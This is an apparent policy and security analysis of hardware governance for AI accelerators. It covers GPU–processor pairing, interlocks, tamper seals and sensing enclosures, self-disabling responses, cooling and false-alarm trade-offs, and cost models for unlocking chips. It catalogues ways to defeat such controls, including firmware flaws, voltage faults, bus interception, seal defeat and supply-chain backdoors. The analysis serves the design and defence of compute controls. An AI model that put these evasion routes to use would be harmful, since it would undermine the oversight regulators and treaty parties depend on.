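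The GPU and the security processor must also be set up to accept only each other. The factory could write each one's public key into the other's permanent memory, or a trusted authority could sign a certificate naming the pair. This setup, called component pairing, makes repairs harder because a GPU would reject a replacement processor until someone authorized the new pair. An attacker could also target the authorization procedure. Apple pairs the iPhone's fingerprint sensor with its security processor. In 2016, some iPhones with replacement sensors stopped working after a software update, and Apple released a fix.

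Even a perfectly secure link can carry a false reading, because authentication protects a reading only after on-die logic signs it. If the owner can reset the GPU's counter or take over the firmware that reads it, the GPU will sign the wrong number and the board processor will accept it.

The H100's identity key, signed reports and PCIe encryption provide some of the necessary parts. A designer would still need to make the GPU check the identity of a particular governance processor and run only when it is present.

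### The external roots of trust on Nvidia boards

Nvidia already puts separate security processors, which it calls external roots of trust (ERoTs), on many of its boards. According to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, the H100's chain of trust starts with a CEC external root of trust "if present" and continues through the on-die Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor and SEC2. A firmware file name in Dell's *PowerEdge* support article identifies the external chip for one version of the H100 as Microchip's CEC1736.

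Nvidia's documents show more of them elsewhere in the server:

| System | What the documents list |
|---|---|
| DGX H100 and H200 servers | ERoTs for the BMC and the CPU's startup firmware |
| GB200 switch system | ERoTs for the BMC, a programmable chip, the CPU's startup firmware and the NVLink switch chips |
| GB300 compute tray | An ERoT in the same firmware bundle as the GPU |
| BlueField network card | An ERoT for the card's BMC, and an internal root of trust for its network and processor components |

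The DGX entries come from Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.04.3*, and the GB300 entry comes from Nvidia's release notes for that rack. It's unclear from the release notes which component the ERoT in the GB300 bundle protects. For BlueField, Nvidia splits the work between a root of trust inside the main chip and another outside it, so one product can use both placements.

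These processors establish what firmware a machine is running. According to Nvidia, each external root of trust (ERoT) reports measurements of itself and of the component it protects. Like the GPU's own attestation reports, these measurements don't show how much work the machine has done. Nvidia's GB200 switch system stores identity keys in an ERoT, an internal root of trust or a TPM, depending on the component.

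A foreign government would also have to trust Nvidia's keys, because Nvidia links all ERoT certificates to its own root certificate and doesn't support alternatives. The words "if present" suggest that some H100 boards start without an external root of trust, which would be another weakness for governance. A compulsory module would need a GPU that cannot start without it.

Dell's article describes an ERoT update that failed because the server's Secure Boot setting blocked it, and Dell recommends turning the setting off. This is reasonable advice for an administrator, but it shows that the owner still controls the host's startup protections. A governance module must check its own updates, whatever the host's settings.

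The rest of the industry is developing similar checks. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers its newer NVLink switch and several generations of network cards. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-center hardware designs, describes how a server can list its devices, collect their signed measurements, verify their certificates, and decide whether to accept each one. In governance, the attacker may own the server, so the GPU and the module have to make that decision themselves.

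### The interlock

An interlock avoids much of this dependence on the GPU. All data entering or leaving the GPU must pass through this component, so it doesn't have to rely on the GPU to report what data the GPU received. If someone removes the interlock without installing a substitute, the GPU loses its data connection.

Petrie and colleagues place the guarantee processor in this position, where it can inspect data and instructions and encrypt outgoing data. The GPU can remain a black box, which helps when its manufacturer won't reveal how it works. Designers could put the interlock on the main die, in a chiplet, in HBM, or in a separate network relay. A simpler version would only read data from a buffer and leave the encryption to other circuits.

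Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could control which GPUs work together. The operator first declares which devices need to exchange data. Each guarantee processor finds its partners' public keys in a local table, or requests the keys and permission from an outside authority. It then creates a random session key for the data it sends, and encrypts that key separately for each approved recipient. GPUs outside the approved group cannot read the traffic even if they receive it.

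With one session key per sender, 10,000 GPUs that all exchanged data would need 10,000 keys, compared with about 50 million if each pair had its own. But one compromised processor would hold the keys of the other 9,999 senders and could read or forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a fingerprint of their past traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries. Switches that perform calculations on passing data would also need to join the protected system, because they have to decrypt the data.

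An interlock controls only the traffic that crosses it. If it is in the network card, it has no control over NVLink traffic, and the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack can exchange data over NVLink without using the network card. VentureBeat gives the rack's GB300 version a peak speed of 1.44 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second. At one tenth of that speed, a month's work would be

0.1 × (1.44 × 10¹⁸) × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ operations,

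slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The training text would not have to cross the network during the run either. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which take up 1.2 terabytes at four bytes each. One drive inside the rack could hold them.

A network-card interlock is therefore much better suited to training runs that span many racks. It can also control a service that answers outside users, since the prompts and answers must cross the card. To control work inside a rack, designers would need interlocks on NVLink and on the connections to the CPUs and drives, or another way to stop the GPUs.

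*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* describes two related network-level proposals. One adds a layer of taps that record traffic. The other sets up "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic, creating a record that the owner can't later rewrite. Neither method requires changes to the GPU die, but the paper does not cover undeclared computing, and a tap on one cluster provides no evidence about another that the owner has hidden.

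Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to modify. They also propose having the card read values from HBM and checking that they are consistent with the traffic leaving the GPU, so an attacker who fakes the memory readings must make them fit the real traffic. How hard this would be is an open research question, and they ask whether a module in HBM or on the main die would be significantly harder to defeat with fake data.

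Interlocks closer to the GPU have to keep up with much faster connections. According to VentureBeat, NVLink bandwidth per GPU doubles from 1.8 terabytes a second on GB300 to 3.6 on Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. HBM bandwidth rises from about 8 to 22 terabytes a second. An NVLink interlock designed for GB300 could handle only half of Rubin's traffic, while a power monitor might need little change.

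### Encryption across a Rubin rack

Nvidia has been extending encryption to more of these connections. One protected mode for systems with several GPUs left NVLink traffic unencrypted. An answer in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could compromise that data, but adds that equipment for decoding Nvidia's proprietary connection may be hard to obtain. That difficulty is weak protection against a state, given that memory interposers have fallen in price.

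Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain in the Vera Rubin NVL72 that covers 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the interconnects between them. The domain protects the GPUs' workloads, memory and registers. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts "every bus", though its account largely repeats Nvidia's claims. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* also describes hardware attestation and encryption across the high-speed interconnects. It adds that Nvidia's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second.

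Nvidia's description mentions GPUs, CPUs and interconnects, but not management controllers or external roots of trust, so it doesn't show that Nvidia encrypts the slower connections a board governance processor would probably use. Encryption between approved components also doesn't require the GPU to stop running when a governance processor is missing.

Stronger encryption can also make an outside module less useful. A tap on an encrypted NVLink connection could measure when data moved and how much, but it couldn't read the contents without a key. An interlock could still cut the connection. If the rules depended on the contents, Nvidia would have to give the governance processor a key or build the check into a component that already decrypts the data. A processor with a key would give attackers another place to steal a model's weights from.

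## Tamper seals, sensing enclosures and self-wiping

A board processor's connection to the GPU is exposed unless an enclosure covers the processor, the GPU and the link between them. The most complete enclosures have four parts. A barrier slows the attacker down, and sensors check whether the barrier is intact. A decision circuit compares the sensor readings with set limits, and if they fall outside, a response circuit wipes secrets or disables the GPU. The simplest enclosures have only the barrier and rely on human inspectors to check it and respond to any tampering.

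### Seals and inspections

The barrier can be a metal case or a hard resin around the components. O'Gara and colleagues suggest setting the components in a material that is hard to cut or dissolve, so that repeating an attack on thousands of devices would cost more. They also suggest mountings that show when someone has taken a device apart and reassembled it.

A seal does the same job on a lid or door. It is a cheap part, such as a cable loop with a unique number, that should break or change visibly when someone opens the enclosure. Inspectors who monitor nuclear materials use seals along with cameras that record day and night. Petrie and Aarne think that both could be fairly simple to adapt to AI chips, and data centers typically already have the cameras.

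Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that one practised person with simple tools could defeat most types of tamper seal, often within minutes. Petrie and Aarne cite this work but argue that an owner would probably struggle to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that an owner tampers with 1,000 of 100,000 GPUs. Inspectors examine 500 GPUs at random and recognize half of the tampered ones they see. The chance that they miss all the tampering is

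(1 − 0.01 × 0.5)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 8%.

If the owner tampers with only 10 GPUs, the chance of escaping detection rises to about 98%. Seals are therefore much better for detecting large-scale license evasion than the theft of a single signing key. Detection also depends on the quality of the seals. If inspectors recognize only 1% of the tampered GPUs they examine, they have to examine about 30,000 GPUs to have a 95% chance of catching the owner who altered 1,000.

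In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues expect that early governance modules will need occasional physical inspections, because nobody could justifiably trust the tamper protection before it has been widely used. Inspectors would need a register of who owns each device and where it is, which some owners will dislike. Between visits, each accelerator could send a frequent "all OK" signal, and inspectors could investigate any that stopped sending it.

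### Meshes and radio sensing

The usual sensor in a tamper-responsive enclosure is a long, thin conductor that winds back and forth through the wall. A circuit inside repeatedly measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge). A drill that cuts the conductor, or presses two parts of it together, changes the reading. An attacker may try to bypass the place they want to cut with a wire, so designers make the conductor narrow, run its lines close together and bury it in resin.

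Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Temperature matters partly because very cold memory keeps its contents for longer after losing power, which could give an attacker time to read a key. Petrie and Aarne recommend spreading the sensors out and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system at one point. O'Gara and colleagues also propose having different protections check and trigger one another, to stop attackers from studying each one separately.

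A mesh has to cover every surface, which is awkward for a server with air vents and cable openings. Radio sensing instead monitors the space inside. A transmitter sends radio waves through the enclosure, and a receiver records the pattern of reflections from the components. A foreign object inside the enclosure changes that pattern.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes tests of a radio-based tamper detection system in which a robot pushed needles into two protected spaces. In an idealized enclosure, the system detected needles less than a millimeter in diameter. It also detected probing of a running 19-inch server during a ten-day experiment. The method proved feasible with cheap off-the-shelf measuring equipment. Petrie and Aarne point out that all the probes were metal, so it's unclear how well the method would detect glass or plastic tools.

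In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) identify three weaknesses in anti-tamper radio: an attacker may manipulate the signals, surrounding noise makes the readings less reliable, and regulations restrict the wide range of frequencies it uses. They add a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves, which gives the same enclosure many different signal patterns. In their experiments, this improved both security and sensitivity. Metal walls might also help by blocking outside noise and containing the system's own signals, although every air vent would weaken this effect.

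### Deriving a key from the enclosure

A mesh in the enclosure wall can also serve as the physically unclonable function (PUF) described earlier. The device then uses its key in four steps:

1. At startup, a circuit measures many small differences in the mesh.
2. It corrects for noise and converts the measurements into a key.
3. The key decrypts the secrets that the device needs.
4. The circuit switches to monitoring the mesh, and deletes the key and the decrypted secrets if the readings change.

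The key disappears from working memory when the power goes off, and drilling through the wall prevents the device from deriving it again. O'Gara and colleagues contrast this with the more common PUFs based on a chip's memory cells, which do not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

The main advantage is that the device needs no battery to protect its secrets while it is off. But deriving the key is too slow to detect an attack while the device is on. Petrie and Aarne say that key generation might take seconds, whereas active sensing responds in closer to milliseconds. A drill advancing at 10 millimeters a second would travel 20 millimeters in two seconds, but only a hundredth of a millimeter in one millisecond. The device therefore has to switch to monitoring in step 4.

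The key is also vulnerable while the device uses it, because it passes through wires and registers that an attacker might read with tiny probes or a laser. A PUF that can generate many different keys helps only partly, because the device needs the same key each time it decrypts the same stored data. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

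An enclosure that relies on active sensing alone needs a battery for its whole life, including shipping and storage. Under the interim flexHEG proposal by Petrie and colleagues, the enclosure triggers its tamper response if the battery fails while external power is off. This stops an attacker from waiting for the battery to run down, but an owner who leaves a GPU in a warehouse for too long could lose it. If the sensors drew 20 microamps, a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery would last 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years. Putting the battery outside the enclosure would make it replaceable and save space inside.

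### Who can trigger the response

If a governance module could trigger the tamper response remotely, someone who took control of the modules could destroy a country's AI chips all at once. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues therefore make the detection and response circuits self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor. A regulator could still stop a GPU by withholding its next license, which does no permanent damage.

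Even with separation, an event such as a cooling failure might trigger thousands of enclosures at once by pushing them past their temperature limits. Wider limits would reduce this risk but give an attacker more room to manipulate the temperature. The interim report says that the false-alarm rate depends on how designers calibrate the sensors and recommends thorough testing.

### The record of certified modules

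The best evidence about sensing enclosures comes from hardware security modules, which store keys for banks and governments. The American standard for these devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. At level 4, the device must detect penetration from any direction and immediately wipe its unencrypted keys. It must also withstand or respond to abnormal voltages and temperatures.

Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices as of April 2025, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. The IBM devices are plug-in cards, and the records for three of them differ:

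| Device | Record |
|---|---|
| IBM 4767 | Level 4 under FIPS 140-2; now on the historical list |
| IBM 4769 | Level 4 as of December 2024 |
| IBM 4770 | Level 4 under FIPS 140-2; active in May 2026, with a sunset date of September 21st, 2026 |

The entries for the 4767 and 4770 come from *Certificate #3164* and *Certificate #4558* of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the certification program with Canada. The 4769 entry comes from *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* in sec-certs, an independent index of certificates. NIST had set September 21st as the date for retiring all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates in favor of the newer FIPS 140-3. Retirement on that date reflects the age of the standard and is not evidence of a breach.

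Both NIST certificates list "N/A" for mitigation of other attacks. Under FIPS 140-2, that heading covers attacks for which the standard has no tests, including power analysis. A level 4 rating is therefore good evidence that an enclosure resists drilling, but little evidence that it resists side-channel attacks. The rating also doesn't include the cost of breaking the enclosure, which a regulator would need to compare with a state's budget.

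Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current IBM and Private Machines devices. This is encouraging, but the manufacturers publish little about their defenses, and a state that had broken a device would have good reason not to disclose it. Petrie and Aarne also mention rumors of more advanced protection in secret US government projects.

In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM device, the 4758, without opening its enclosure. They used a weakness in the commands that its software accepted, along with about $1,000 of code-breaking equipment. The attack shows that a strong enclosure can't protect a key if the software inside can be made to reveal it, but it isn't evidence that the tamper sensors failed.

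Certification also has a narrower goal than governance. The security policy for one level 4 IBM coprocessor, reproduced by sec-certs, describes a device that retains its secrets despite foreseeable attacks. Wiping the keys is a complete defense for a bank's coprocessor, which is useless without them, but a GPU's main value is its computing power, which doesn't depend on a key.

### What wiping does not stop

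Wiping protects anything an attacker wanted to steal. Once the signing key and the key that encrypts a model's weights are erased, the attacker can't forge that GPU's reports or read any weights stored on the device. The regulator will also stop receiving valid reports and can investigate.

Wiping the module's secrets would not restrict a GPU that needs only license checks to run, because those checks use only a public key. A covert adversary would still fear that missing reports would reveal the tampering, but an overt one could run the GPU unmonitored at full speed if it could also remove the license check.

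Wiping enforces a rule only if it destroys something the GPU needs, such as a key held by a paired board processor. If the GPU runs only while it receives messages authenticated with that key, wiping the key stops the GPU. To restart it, an attacker would have to alter the GPU die or get the manufacturer to authorize a new processor.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting a key that the GPU needs to start up, and say that some commercial security modules already do this. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues discuss a similar response for data centers in countries whose governments might seize the chips. Wiping is easier to rely on there because the company running the data center may want it to work.

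### Ways to disable a GPU

| Response | Requires changes to the GPU die? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the paired processor's key | Yes, to make the GPU depend on the processor | An attacker may alter the die or authorize a new pair |
| Wipe the key to encrypted firmware | Not necessarily | One readable copy works on every GPU |
| Delete calibration data | Depends on where the GPU stores it | An attacker who has the tuning procedure can recreate the data |
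| Apply excessive voltage | No | The device must keep enough energy stored |
| Set on-die antifuses | Yes | It's unclear whether attackers could repair them at scale |
| Ignite or release a destructive material | No | Safety and manufacturing problems |

Encrypted firmware is probably the cheapest of these options and the easiest to defeat, because of the single-leak problem described earlier. It is even less suitable for existing GPUs, because Nvidia distributes the GPU System Processor's firmware publicly with its drivers. For encryption to work, a manufacturer would have to keep some essential part of the firmware secret from the first shipment onward.

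Calibration data is somewhat better. High-speed connections between chips depend on finely tuned electrical settings, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting after tampering. If the right settings differ from one GPU to the next, a leaked set would be useful for only one GPU. However, the manufacturer must have a procedure for finding the settings, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who obtained this procedure could apply it to every GPU.

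When the sensors detect tampering, large capacitors that charged during normal operation discharge into critical parts of the chip, and the excessive voltage permanently damages them. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it requires only simple additions around the existing die. The capacitors lose their charge when the device is off for long periods, so a battery would have to keep them charged.

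Designers could spread the damage across the die by placing thousands or millions of antifuses, which are one-time memory cells, in components such as the multiplication circuits. Those components would stop working once the cells changed. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues prefer antifuses partly because an attacker can't reset them by depositing electrons, and suggest placing them far from the chip's surface. They ask whether an automated focused ion beam could repair antifuses quickly. If each repair took a minute, restoring 10,000 antifuses on one GPU would take one machine about a week.

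Destructive materials don't require changes to the die. The most discussed is nanothermite, which a manufacturer could add during packaging. A small electrical pulse ignites it, producing intense heat. According to the interim report, an inspector could easily see that the chip no longer works, and the damage would make the chip harder to reverse-engineer. O'Gara and colleagues also cite research on acids and on materials that expand and shatter the chip.

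*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests in which licensed specialists used small commercial explosives on Nvidia P100s, a data-center GPU from 2016. In eight tests with different arrangements, they destroyed the chip four times and dislodged it once. The other three tests left the chip intact or had no clear effect. The speaker calls the method reliable, but that seems true only of certain arrangements.

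The listed setup had no tamper sensor, so the tests provide no evidence about detection or false alarms. The speaker acknowledges that operators would need permits, trained staff and a certified container to make the device safe to ship and handle. As of late 2026, no public test appears to have combined a sensing enclosure, a destructive response and a current data-center GPU at full power.

### Getting the heat out

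An Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, far more than a hardware security module, and all of this heat has to cross the enclosure. Metal walls alone are not the problem. For a flat layer, the temperature difference between its two sides is

Δ*T* = *qL* ÷ (*kA*),

where *q* is the heat flow, *L* the thickness, *k* the material's thermal conductivity and *A* the area.

In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues apply this to a copper wall two centimeters thick over an 820 mm² die that produces 700 watts. The die would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall, or 62°C if the outside stayed at 20°C. The B200 produces more heat but has two large dies. If their combined area is about 1,600 mm², the difference is

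1,200 × 0.02 ÷ (401 × 0.0016) ≈ 37°C.

These estimates leave out the thermal resistance where surfaces meet, which would make the chip hotter, and the sideways spread of heat through the copper, which would make it cooler. They also assume a cooling system can hold the outside of the wall at 20°C.

The sensor is a bigger problem because manufacturers often print tamper meshes on plastic film, which conducts heat roughly 2,000 times less well than copper. By the same formula, a film a tenth of a millimeter thick would add about 375°C, so this kind of mesh can't go between the die and its cooler. The designer would have to use a material that conducts heat much better or extend the enclosure to include the cooler.

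If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to carry the heat out. Air needs openings, which an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam, which would let air through without leaving a straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could detect changes to the foam's shape. The interim report notes that the foam might require high-pressure airflow.

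Liquid cooling needs smaller openings. Water that warms by 10°C can remove 1,200 watts at a flow of about 1.7 liters a minute. The pipes could pass through the wall behind a protective layer similar to the foam. Or the enclosure could contain a closed loop of liquid that transfers its heat to outside water at the wall. This keeps outside pipes away from the GPU, but nobody can repair the loop's pump without opening the enclosure.

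### Repairs inside a sealed enclosure

Ideally, nobody would open an enclosure after the factory closed it. Meta's experience with Llama 3 shows how difficult this would be. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or one about every 2.8 hours. Over about 2,370 GPU-years of running time, that is 0.20 interruptions per GPU per year.

Not all of the 466 interruptions involved hardware. Applying the 78% share of confirmed hardware issues to all of them gives at most 363 hardware interruptions, or 0.15 per GPU per year. Technicians can fix many such faults by restarting a machine or replacing a part elsewhere in the data center, so they should have to open enclosures less often than that.

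According to the interim report, operators with one accelerator per enclosure would swap out the whole unit if it is faulty, as they do now. The manufacturer would then repair or destroy the old unit at a secure site. For larger enclosures, Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare GPUs and leaving failed ones in place, as solid-state drives do with worn-out memory. If a quarter of the hardware interruptions were permanent GPU failures, a rack of 72 GPUs would lose about 13 in five years.

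Spare chips are easier to use in some systems than in others. In an NVL72, every GPU connects to central switches, so the others can keep working together when one fails. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, pass data to their neighbors in a grid, so a failed chip is harder to route around. Spare GPUs don't help when a sealed pump, power supply or switch fails.

When maintenance requires opening the enclosure, technicians have to do it under supervision. Petrie and Aarne recommend strict rules for these visits, because an owner could disguise tampering as maintenance. If the tamper response permanently disables GPUs, technicians also need an authorized way to turn that response off, and an attacker could try to steal or imitate the authorization.

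### False alarms

Suppose that an enclosure triggers falsely once every 1,000 years on average. A company with 100,000 separately enclosed GPUs would then have

100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 false triggers a year.

If each GPU had one false trigger every 1,000 years on average, a company with 100,000 GPUs would have about 100 false triggers a year. If each one permanently disabled a $30,000 GPU, the company would lose $3 million a year, or 0.1% of what it paid for the GPUs. Over five years the loss would be 0.5%, which is below the 1% to 2% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne think developers would typically accept. If each GPU had one false trigger every ten years, the company would lose 10,000 GPUs a year, and the system would be unusable.

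O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could interfere with training on thousands of chips. At Meta's interruption rate, 100,000 GPUs would already have about 54 interruptions a day, and false triggers at the rate above would add only about one every four days. But most interruptions end with a restart or a repair, whereas each false trigger would destroy a GPU.

A company would also find it hard to verify such a low rate before deployment. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 device-years, it would need about 3,000 device-years without a false trigger, for example from running 3,000 enclosures for a year. The ten-day radio experiment amounts to less than 0.03 device-years.

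False alarms would be less harmful if an enclosure only wiped its keys instead of permanently disabling the GPU, because the manufacturer could inspect the GPU, install new keys and return it. Owners could then accept more sensitive sensors, which would catch more attacks. Permanent disablement is necessary mainly when an overt adversary would ignore the wiped keys and keep using the GPU.

Requiring two sensors to agree before triggering the response would also reduce false alarms, but an attacker would then need to defeat only one of them. The attacker has to defeat both if either sensor can trigger the response alone.

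### Choosing the size of the enclosure

The four main options for a GB200 system are an enclosure around a chip, a board, a tray or a rack:

| Enclosure | GPUs inside | Hardware interruptions a year, at most | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 0.15 | Protects the GPU from early in the supply chain | Must be very thin or contain its own cooler |
| Board | 2 | 0.3 | Covers the link to a board processor | Must fit around a particular board design |
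| Tray | 4 | 0.6 | Can follow standard tray dimensions | Many data, power and cooling connections cross the wall |
| Rack | 72 | 11 | NVLink traffic stays inside | Frequent repairs, and one breach exposes every GPU |

The interruption figures apply Meta's rate for H100s, so they are only a rough guide to newer systems.

The boundary also determines how much data needs encryption. With a chip-sized enclosure, data sent over NVLink leaves the protected area, so the GPU should encrypt it. With a rack-sized enclosure, only traffic to other racks and the wider network needs encryption. A rack-sized enclosure also needs far fewer cooling connections through its boundary, because one large pair of pipes can replace 72 small pairs.

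A larger enclosure does not change the expected number of lost GPUs if the false-trigger rate per enclosure stays the same. A company with 100,000 GPUs and one enclosure around each 72-GPU rack would have about 1,390 enclosures and 1.4 false triggers a year. Each would disable 72 GPUs, so the average loss would still be 100 a year. But the losses would come in large, disruptive batches, and a rack probably has a higher false-trigger rate because it has more sensors, fans and moving liquid.

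For a governance module on a separate board, an enclosure the size of a board or tray seems the best compromise. It covers the exposed connection between the module and the GPU, and operators can replace the whole unit when something fails. A rack-sized enclosure is more attractive when time is short, because it is probably quicker to design.

Some data centers may install rack enclosures anyway to protect their models from spies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks around systems that hold the weights of the models it covers, along with secure entrances to the building. The shielding blocks radio emissions that could leak information. A manufacturer would still have to add sensors, backup power and a way to disable the GPUs to make such a rack tamper-responsive.

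## What an attack costs under each placement, and what combining them adds

Almost any governance module can be defeated by someone with enough money, so it is useful to compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker gains. Even a "tamper-proof" device, as O'Gara and colleagues define it, only has to withstand the capabilities and budget of every relevant attacker. They call a device "tamper-resistant" if tampering with it costs more than some, but not all, relevant attackers can pay.

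### A cost model for unlocking chips

Suppose that an attacker wants to free *n* chips from their license checks. The total cost is

*F* + *nc*,

where *F* is the one-time cost of finding a method and *c* is the cost of using it on each chip. If each unlocked chip is worth *v* to the attacker, the attack pays when

*n*(*v* − *c*) > *F*.

The attacker breaks even at *F* ÷ (*v* − *c*) chips if *c* is below *v*, and loses money at any number of chips if *c* is above *v*. A rational attacker's *v* is no higher than the cost of getting the same computing power another way, such as by buying unrestricted chips on the black market.

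The cost per chip has to include chips that the attacker ruins. If each attempt costs *a*, succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise destroys a chip worth *k*, then

*c* = [*a* + *k*(1 − *s*)] ÷ *s*.

With *a* at $5,000 and *k* at $30,000, each unlocked chip costs $13,750 at a success rate of 80%, and $40,000 at 50%.

The figures in the table below are illustrative, not measured, and use $30,000 for *v* and *k*. Those for the enclosed board processor are based on $2,000 per attempt and a 90% success rate. The last row uses the low end of the earlier estimate for making 1,000 edits to one chip.

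| Attack | *F* | *c* | Chips needed to break even | Cost of unlocking 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw, either placement | $5 million | $10 | 167 | $5.1 million |
| Bypassing an exposed board processor | $1 million | $500 | 34 | $6 million |
| Bypassing a board processor in a tamper-responsive enclosure | $10 million | $5,556 | 410 | $66 million |
| Overriding a single stop signal on the die | $20 million | $13,750 | 1,231 | $158 million |
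| Bypassing 1,000 security blocks on the die | $20 million | $100,000 | Never pays | $1.02 billion |

The 10,000 unlocked chips would be worth $300 million, so every attack except the last is profitable at that scale.

A firmware flaw defeats either placement because the attacker can copy the method to every chip of the same model for almost nothing. Making the flaw ten times as expensive to find would raise the break-even point only to about 1,670 chips, a small fraction of those in a large data center. An attacker who uses precise physical editing, however, must repeat the work on every chip and risk ruining the chip each time.

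O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying chip designs so that a firmware flaw affects fewer chips. They also point out that attackers have to start again if each new generation fixes the flaws of the last. They assume that accelerators last around three years or that new generations arrive every two. But searching for flaws would still be profitable. If 100,000 chips had ten different designs, an attacker who paid *F* for each design would spend $50 million to unlock chips worth $3 billion.

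Licenses can also force owners to install fixes. Petrie and Aarne describe licenses that specify a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with an older version stops working. This protects chips that nobody has unlocked yet, but a chip already running the attacker's firmware can ignore the requirement.

Some evidence suggests that people will modify GPU hardware in large numbers if it is profitable. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. These conversions did not require defeating a governance module, but they suggest that a low *c* is realistic for board-level changes.

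### Which comparisons rest on experiments

In the next table, E marks a result from an experiment on comparable hardware, and A marks a conclusion based on argument alone. Most of the attack classes come from Petrie and Aarne's threat analysis.

| Attack class | Module on the GPU die | Separate board processor |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | Can open every chip of one model (A) | Can open every module of one model (A); a flaw in accepted commands exposed an IBM module's key (E) |
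| Voltage faults | Defeated security cores inside AMD processors (E) | Likely to work unless the enclosure protects the power circuits (A) |
| Reading or changing signals to the GPU | Hard, because signals stay inside the package (A) | Inexpensive equipment did both on TPM connections (E) |
| Presenting another GPU's report | Worked against Nvidia's attestation (E) | Works unless the processor can identify its GPU (A) |
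| Editing circuits | Hard on small features, at a disputed cost (A) | Easier on an older manufacturing process (A) |
| Opening the enclosure | Leaves the attacker with a package that is hard to alter (A) | Exposes the connection to the GPU (A) |
| Backdoor added in design or manufacture | Hard to find in a proprietary GPU (A) | Easier to find in a small chip with a published design (A) |
| Secretly joining two clusters | Detectable if the module monitors all the GPU's connections (A) | Missed if the traffic does not pass the module (A) |
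| Stolen license-signing key | Opens every chip (A) | Opens every chip (A) |

None of these experiments involved an attack on an AI governance module. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated Petrie's distributed blocks or the flexHEG design, or tested either against physical attacks.

The evidence is also uneven. Researchers can test an exposed connection with a few hundred dollars of equipment, but editing a modern GPU requires an expensive laboratory and a supply of expensive chips. The lack of a published attack of that kind may therefore reflect its price as much as its difficulty. Successful attacks on other on-die modules are another reason for caution. According to Bellemare, attackers have succeeded against some secure environments in smartphones that were meant to resist side-channel attacks and fault injection.

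### A company under domestic oversight

Petrie and Aarne consider four cases, which differ in what the attacker wants and whether being caught matters. A company that has to obey domestic rules fears detection, and this adds another cost. If inspectors catch it with probability *d* and the penalty is *L*, tampering pays only when

*n*(*v* − *c*) − *F* > *dL*.

By the illustrative figures, the company would gain about $14.4 million from tampering with 1,000 GPUs whose board processors are in enclosures. It had a 92% chance of being caught in the earlier inspection example, so any penalty above about $16 million would make the tampering unprofitable.

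For domestic regulation, a board processor is probably sufficient, although an on-die module would be harder to alter. Tamper evidence is also sufficient, because the government can fine a company that tampers or prosecute its managers. Petrie and Aarne think even software backed by a trusted execution environment may be secure enough for this purpose, since a company would struggle to hide a major attack on it. Ansari suggests adapting the GPU's existing performance counters where cloud providers cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against an adversary.

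Seals don't help with attacks that leave no physical marks. Petrie and Aarne warn that a company could buy information about a firmware flaw and later claim that any violation was accidental. It could also exploit an ambiguity in the rules, for example by arranging a forbidden workload so that the module classifies it as permitted. A regulator can be fairly confident in the module's security against large-scale physical tampering, but should be less confident against these methods, whichever placement it chooses.

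### A state hiding a treaty breach

A state with something to hide also fears detection, but it has a much larger budget and may have helped to design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could influence an enclosure's design to make it vulnerable to a particular laser attack, or build an electrical weakness into an interlock. Ansari considers such supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than editing chips one at a time, because a single backdoor can affect an entire production run. In the cost model, the state pays *F* before the treaty takes effect, and *c* is then close to zero.

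The better placement therefore depends on who makes the GPUs. If the state imports them from a manufacturer that the other parties trust, an on-die module is better because its measurements never leave the chip. If the state makes its own GPUs, the other parties should prefer a separate processor from a manufacturer they trust, ideally positioned as an interlock so that it doesn't have to rely on the GPU's reports.

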